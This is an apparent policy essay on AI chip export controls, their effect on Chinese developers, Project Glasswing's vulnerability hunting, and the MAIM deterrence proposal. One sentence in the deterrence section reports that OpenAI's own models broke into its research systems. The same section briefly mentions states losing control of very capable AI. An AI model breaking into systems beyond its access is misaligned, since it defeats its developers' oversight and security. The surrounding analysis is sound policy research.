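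In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed soon after launch. American companies helped to investigate Chinese launch failures, and the US government accused them of passing on know-how that could improve China's missiles. Congress responded by requiring the State Department to license commercial satellites as weapons from March 1999. This slowed approvals and, in practice, ended launches of American satellites in China. European manufacturers began designing satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched one of them in 2007.

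According to a much-repeated estimate, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent before the change to about 50 percent within a decade. The timing fits the stricter rules, but they were not the only possible cause. Demand slumped after the technology crash of 2000, and European companies were becoming stronger competitors anyway. The market was also small enough for single orders to affect the figures. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points of market share.

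The satellite export rules very likely cost American companies some sales, especially to customers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch, but they probably didn't cause the whole 33-point loss. Nobody seems to have shown how much the rules slowed China's missile development. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules, though it kept the restrictions on China.

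### Which cases does AI resemble?

In a 2023 study of dual-use technology and arms control, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see a great deal to catch a violation. If the technology is widely used in both, giving inspectors that much access can expose other secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both problems are present.

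AI is hard to inspect for two reasons. An inspector can't tell whether a chip is being used for military or civilian purposes without seeing what it is running, and a data centre's owner has good reason to refuse, because the inspector would also see customers' business. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, since uranium enriched for a bomb differs measurably from ordinary reactor fuel. Vaynman and Volpe describe these problems in agreements between rivals, but an export official who has to judge a buyer's intentions faces much the same difficulty.

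AI chips most resemble the goods CoCom controlled. They are physical and expensive, and some steps in making them have fewer suppliers than any controlled nuclear good. The lithography scanner, though, is the closest match to the Leningrad milling machines. A diverted scanner could print chips for years, while a diverted chip adds only its own computing power. By the National Academies panel's reasoning, the machines that make chips deserve stricter protection than the chips.

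The centrifuge is a less reassuring comparison. Controls on it weakened because the technology needed to make a bomb stayed the same while manufacturing improved everywhere, and a bomb made with 1960s centrifuges would be as destructive today as it was then. Kemp's argument therefore applies almost unchanged to a group that needs only one dangerous AI capability, but not to a state trying to keep up with the frontier.

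Miller's findings suggest that withholding chips could also put pressure on countries that depend on them. Belfield proposes a version of this in which only countries with approved rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. He says the idea makes much less sense if developers learn to train frontier models with far less computing power. It should work better on Malaysia than on China, which is trying to end its dependence on imported chips.

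The satellite case shows that controls can drive customers to other suppliers. European companies could already build good satellites in 1999, whereas Huawei can't yet meet demand for AI chips at home. Allies matter for the same reason. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls one country's controls "futile" if buyers can easily get the technology from its partners.

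Published model weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. Guarding weights that a developer keeps on its own servers can still delay the spread of frontier AI, because few organisations can train a frontier model themselves. Strong encryption was harder to contain because foreign mathematicians could write it without stealing anything. Chinese developers of open-weight models resemble the missile sellers outside the control regime, because they can supply what American companies withhold.

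Allison and Herzog doubt the more hopeful view that governments will struggle to use AI in weapons programmes, as they struggled with earlier technologies that depended on complex hardware. Companies are already improving general-purpose AI for ordinary customers, so a government's own scientists may know how to use it before any weapons programme begins.

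## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

Nobody can directly measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. Comparing the years before and after the controls began in October 2022 doesn't help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and AI spending then soared worldwide. The controls also took time to have an effect. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China and could lawfully sell there until October 2023, so R1's success in January 2025 was a poor test of a ban on such chips. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also kept out chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell, which makes the effect of the controls even harder to isolate.

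The remaining evidence is indirect. It is fairly good on how much computing power China has, but much weaker on how good Chinese models would be without the chip controls.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were roughly a third of the country's computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Simple arithmetic on those rounded figures gives China's share of the world total:

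3% × 3 ≈ 9%

9% − 3% ≈ 6% without smuggling

Smuggling may therefore have increased China's share by half, but the share was still small. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world total, about eight times as much as everyone in China put together. Uncertainty about smuggling doesn't change this comparison much. Epoch's figures imply that China had made or lawfully bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the low end of the smuggling estimate to that gives China about 7 percent of the world total, and adding the high end gives about 13 percent.

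These shares leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A site as large as the one planned for ByteDance in Southeast Asia would add more than two percentage points.

The controls also made lawful computing power expensive. Before April 2025, Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that stayed within the American rules of the time. Epoch counts those chips as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents:

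$18 billion ÷ 220,000 ≈ $82,000 per H100-equivalent

In one smuggling case in Epoch's database, H100s were valued at about $25,000 each, so the H20's buyers paid more than three times as much for the same amount of arithmetic. This comparison understates the H20's value a little, because its fast memory made it better at running trained models.

### Shortages at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has been unusually open about its chip shortage. When it launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. It also warned that capacity would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's new systems to ship in quantity, the South China Morning Post reported.

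In May DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75 percent and called the cut permanent, but in August it raised the price of a million output tokens from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at quieter times. It wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. By mid-November some users of the free app were reaching a daily limit in less than two hours. These users blamed a lack of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026), but DeepSeek gave no public explanation.

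Rationing doesn't prove that the controls are to blame. One of DeepSeek's models was the most used on OpenRouter that week, and any company can run short when demand grows that fast. DeepSeek also encourages demand with low prices. Even after the increase, V4 Pro cost about a quarter as much as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The reasons for V4's late release are similarly mixed. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), blames the delay partly on moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. DeepSeek also had a serious training failure in mid-2025, disagreed internally about what to do next and lost researchers to competitors. It postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and money. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek suffered more than other Chinese developers because it was under pressure to prove that domestic chips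 could do the job. It ended up training V4 on Nvidia chips. So the American controls probably contributed to the delay, but so did Chinese industrial policy and DeepSeek's own choices.

Companies can use a shortage as an excuse to raise prices, but black-market prices also suggest that chips are scarce. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one unnamed person quoted by Reuters in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. American controls account for only part of the increase, because Beijing was also limiting H200 imports and memory had become more expensive everywhere.

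### Which chips trained the models?

In February 2026 a US official told Reuters (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026) that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs that it had used them.

Nine months later UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, said it had found such signs in the published weights. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, have 132. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training leaves a few of the original numbers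 almost unchanged, so researchers can recreate the starting numbers for different chip layouts and see which set matches the published weights.

Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had traces matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that in a test on real hardware, a B300, which is a Blackwell chip, reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek's V4-Flash, while an H100, from the older Hopper generation, could not reproduce them. The newest models examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

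The researchers say their findings don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Renting Blackwell chips abroad was generally lawful when the companies trained these models. A developer could also set up a model on one chip and train it on another. By mid-November, no outside team had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

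If the findings are correct, the controls did not keep some of China's best developers from using Nvidia's recent chips. The findings also suggest that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate replacement, since these companies went to some trouble to use American ones.

### A small gap between models

CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, has consistently found Chinese models behind the frontier. In November 2025 it rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July. DeepSeek's own technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the gap at a smaller three to six months, based on tests of reasoning, though ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt longer.

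DeepSeek published R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. These estimates come from different tests, so they can't establish a trend, but they give no clear sign that the gap has grown steadily since then.

Some comparisons show no gap. In July, Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the same month, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at cyber tasks. People voting on answers to everyday requests may not notice differences in ability that determine whether a model can break into a network.

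China can come this close with a small share of the world's chips because one good model needs only a tiny part of a country's computing power. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. At the efficiency assumed earlier for GPT-4, that is about 5.4 million chip-hours. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents:

5.4 million ÷ 2 million ≈ 2.7 hours

All of China's chips working together could in theory have done the final training run in under three hours, though in practice a company would use a small fraction of them for weeks. Most of a developer's other computing power goes to experiments and answering customers' queries, and a shortage can limit both without lowering the finished model's score. Chinese developers can also run fewer experiments by reading what leading developers publish or by distilling those developers' models.

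The gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Suppose the controls tripled the cost of computing power, as the H20's price suggests. By the earlier formula, they would delay a buyer by about a year if costs fall threefold each year, or just under six months if costs fall tenfold. The Chinese gap of four to eight months roughly matches the second case, but American developers might have been that far ahead even if the controls caused no delay.

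### What the controls cost companies

In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli studied how American suppliers fared when Washington restricted sales to particular Chinese companies. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including unrestricted ones. The researchers found no evidence that supply chains then moved back to the United States or to friendly countries. The suppliers lost $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell.

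Suppliers also became less likely to take on new Chinese customers, fearing that the goods would end up with a restricted company. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the research, says the effect on Chinese companies was limited. But that finding covers many kinds of technology, and finding another supplier, which buyers of ordinary components can often do, is much harder for buyers of frontier AI chips.

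The $130 billion is also a fall in the suppliers' market value, not a yearly loss of sales. Nvidia shows that a chip company can do very well without China while its products are scarce. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, roughly double that of a year earlier, and licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up only about 2 percent of it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because so many other customers are waiting, The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Such losses would matter more if the worldwide shortage ended.

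### The H20 ban and its reversal

Washington has twice loosened the controls, which is the closest thing available to an experiment.

In April 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped most sales. Over the next three months smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch cites. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. Some Chinese companies were evidently willing to buy a weaker legal chip instead of a smuggled one, so banning the weaker chip helped the smugglers.

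The test ended almost immediately because Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips over security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia stopped making the H20, leaving about 700,000 chips idle. Nobody knows whether smuggling then increased again.

### The H200 sales

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Officials seem to have hoped that this would slow China's push to make its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newer ones out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main terms of the January 2026 rule:

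- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect its 25 percent tariff.

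Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By mid-May it had delivered none, even though Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy them, apparently up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which reportedly worried that the chips might have hidden vulnerabilities.

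Beijing later allowed in a limited number of H200 chips. In July The Information reported that officials would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. CNA reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

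An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that stockpile was nearly as large as Epoch's estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It would have increased China's computing power at that date by about 30 percent.

The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to late October. At $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier, or may not yet have counted them as sold.

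On 17 November Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, but former chief executive Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had left Nvidia the week before.

The H200 episode is weak evidence on whether more chips would have improved Chinese models, because so few arrived. Chinese companies ordered American chips when they could, including more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, but Chinese officials restricted H200s to protect domestic chipmakers. The US government therefore can't assume that chips it approves for export will reach Chinese developers, or that selling them will keep China dependent on Nvidia.

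### What each side should expect to see

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's chips, rationing at DeepSeek and black-market chip prices. They can also explain why the best Chinese models are still close to the frontier, since the controls cut into experiments and serving customers first, and a determined company can protect its main training run for a while. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, but Tencent has little to gain from telling investors that it is short of chips.

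Chatham House argues that the controls will largely fail. It accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but says that better algorithms and smuggling let developers work around the limits. It also says that getting AI into wide use matters as much as building the best model, and China's position on OpenRouter supports this. The claim about algorithms is now harder to judge. Chatham House credited DeepSeek's success to better methods instead of the most advanced chips, but the traces in V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek had used both.

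If computing power is a serious limit, Chinese developers should fall further behind as frontier training becomes more expensive, especially on long tasks that need a lot of computing. If they can keep working around the controls, the gap should stay at a few months or shrink, and more Chinese companies should train leading models on domestic chips. There are a few early signs of a move to domestic chips. Zhipu trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, and Meituan says it used its own specialised chips for its LongCat-2.0 model. But Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) suggests that training large models on Chinese chips is still rare.

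The chip controls have very likely left Chinese developers with fewer and more expensive chips. They may also have delayed China's best models by some months, but nobody has yet shown that they did.

The remote access rule could provide a better test. If BIS refuses most licences for existing data centres and the next large Chinese models arrive late, supporters of the controls will have stronger evidence than they have today. But Beijing could make up part of the loss by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong, which would make the rule's effect hard to measure.

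## What can be done with the time that controls buy?

Delaying harm has some value in itself, but most of the value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. If a control keeps a dangerous hacking ability from criminals for six months and nobody repairs any software in that time, the criminals can do the same damage six months later.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when a frontier model first shows an ability and ends when the ability is widely available. In between, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer is short, because open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months.

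Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back a new ability for a while, so the buffer ends later. Researchers can also get better at forecasting which abilities are coming, so preparation starts sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what preparation could involve. It separates measures that change which AI abilities exist and who gets them, such as chip controls and model safeguards, from measures that reduce the harm those abilities do. The first kind is like cutting carbon emissions, and the second is like building flood defences.

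Their example of adaptation is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can avoid some attempts by making staff contact details hard to find, and defend itself by training staff and limiting who may open sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful. The table applies the same scheme to larger attacks, using suggestions from Bernardi and colleagues for cyber attacks and from Toner for biological ones.

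| | Cyber attack on infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Better detection of intruders, agreements to prosecute attackers abroad | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defend | AI tools for defenders, networks for sharing warnings | Disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment |
| Remedy | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation | Vaccines and treatments that makers can scale up quickly |

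### Screening DNA orders

In the long run, Sytsma would focus less on controlling models and more on controlling the inputs needed to turn an AI ability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce even after the models are widespread.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA works equally well whether an attacker used a paid AI account, a downloaded model or a stolen one. A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a specialist company, which builds the molecule and posts it back. Before building it, the company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. An attacker might use an AI model to work out what to order, but would still need the company to ship it.

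Screening also has gaps. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't check, and could split a dangerous sequence into pieces and order them from different companies. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site. Software that looks for known pathogens can also miss new designs, which matters more if AI gets better at producing them. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a model. Those rules relied on conditions attached to federal research funding, which would not cover a privately funded buyer, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

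One scarce input to a cyber attack is an unrepaired flaw in the target's software. A model can't exploit a repaired flaw, so the obvious use of a delay is to find and repair flaws early.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public. The organisations included Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*.

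Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Repairs came much more slowly. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches and notes that only 33 organisations supplied data.

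Outsiders can't check most of this. In June, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Outsiders can check Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this search, and Coopersmith recorded the May figures for reports and patches (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).

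| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck judges the record more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger by all 37,966 findings, which gives a repair rate of 0.6 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this criticism against Anthropic's figures and thinks it is only partly right. The 37,966 findings are unconfirmed candidates, and nobody can patch a flaw that Anthropic hasn't yet reported. Dividing the 629 patches by the 5,087 reports is fairer, and the resulting rate of 12 percent is still low.

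VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since attackers have less chance to exploit a flaw that maintainers fix early. VulnCheck has better evidence that the reports can waste maintainers' effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but the new service sends its findings without human review, so the maintainers have to check them.

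### How long did the head start last?

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed AISI's simulated network attack, went online 100 days after Glasswing began, and its weights were due by day 111. It was weaker than Mythos Preview, so defenders kept part of their lead for longer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. By convention, whoever found it then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. That makes 59 days, so a partner had to report a flaw by about 29 May for users to be safe by day 111.

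Most repairs didn't go that smoothly. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 61 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch in November, more than five months later. Some of the reports may have been wrong, and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, but Anthropic's two-week average evidently leaves out many flaws that nobody had fixed. Its count of patches also doesn't measure how many users installed them.

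The backlog gives another measure. Between the two dates in the table, 164 days apart, maintainers released about 3.2 patches a day:

(629 − 97) ÷ 164 ≈ 3.2

(5,087 − 629) ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1,390 days

At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Several had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A chip control that doubled an attacker's costs would delay the attacker by less than eight months if costs fell by two-thirds each year. Money and staff for maintainers would probably achieve more than a few extra months of secrecy.

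Anthropic also now expects less time for repairs, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaws. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still holding serious reports more than 90 days old, and that it expects repairs to critical infrastructure to take longer than 30 days. Publication warns users who don't have a patch yet, but it also helps attackers find the flaw.

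### Who missed out?

Few of the first partners were power, water or healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June, partly to fill those gaps. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools. Ten days later, Anthropic switched off the successor model, Mythos 5, for at least two weeks because of the US order against foreigners' access.

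Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Anthropic dropped that rule in May, Quartz (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that most financial supervisors were outside the programme, so they could not easily learn what the model had found in the banks they oversee.

An organisation can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. Organisations have the most to lose if they run old or specialised software whose makers were not partners, or if they can't install updates quickly. In October Anthropic opened the programme to more security teams and set up three levels of access, with the US government helping to vet applicants for the least restricted level.

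### Where preparation falls short

Some harms have no ready defence. Toner's suggestions for biology include a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly increase vaccine production. Both would take years. Protective equipment is quicker to buy, but it only limits an outbreak. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short and that several new threats could arrive at once. There might be no buffer at all if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking.

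Repairs can also help attackers, because criminals can study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack users who have not yet installed it. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed this.

Repairing software also does little against a rival state that uses AI to find submarines or plan operations. Toner limits her argument to misuse by criminals and terrorists, and thinks chip controls are more realistic for limiting how many actors can build the largest computing clusters.

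Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience can give one state an advantage over another. A country that adopts AI later but suffers fewer accidents and attacks could end up with more of the benefits than one that adopted it first. That is plausible for economic competition, where gains build up over years. Resilience would help much less in a military contest if an enemy could already track the country's submarines.

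### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state that rushes to build AI far more capable than people could lose control of it, endangering every country, or keep control and dominate the rest. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, first by covertly disrupting the training and, if that fails, by attacking the data centres. A government that expects this has less reason to rush. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on how they would escalate, build data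 centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to know what is happening inside.

Terrorists have no large AI project to sabotage, so the strategy adds strict non-proliferation: tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner replies that a rule to stop the spread of a given AI ability becomes more invasive each year as the ability gets cheaper. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium.

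The disagreement is often smaller than it sounds. Toner finds that many people who call for non-proliferation only want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which she supports. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, and the falling costs described earlier are a strong reason to doubt that this can be done.

Deterrence has different problems. Sabotage looks feasible, since OpenAI's own models got into its research systems in July 2026. But sabotage would only set a project back, whereas nuclear retaliation would destroy the country that attacked. The developer may also have copies of the weights elsewhere. A rival also has to know when to act, and a better training method, unlike a nuclear test, might leave no sign outside the company. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves list watching rival projects and agreeing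 on thresholds among the hardest problems. A wrong guess could lead one nuclear power to bomb another's data centre over an ordinary commercial model.

Many of the data centres are also in other countries. If the United States attacked a site in Southeast Asia where a Chinese company was training a model, it would be attacking a country outside the contest. Washington and Beijing would also have to threaten each other's AI projects while cooperating to keep AI from terrorists. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, by American and Chinese experts, explores whether such cooperation is feasible. Cooperation would require the two governments to share information about dangerous abilities and weak points, which each could also use to plan sabotage.
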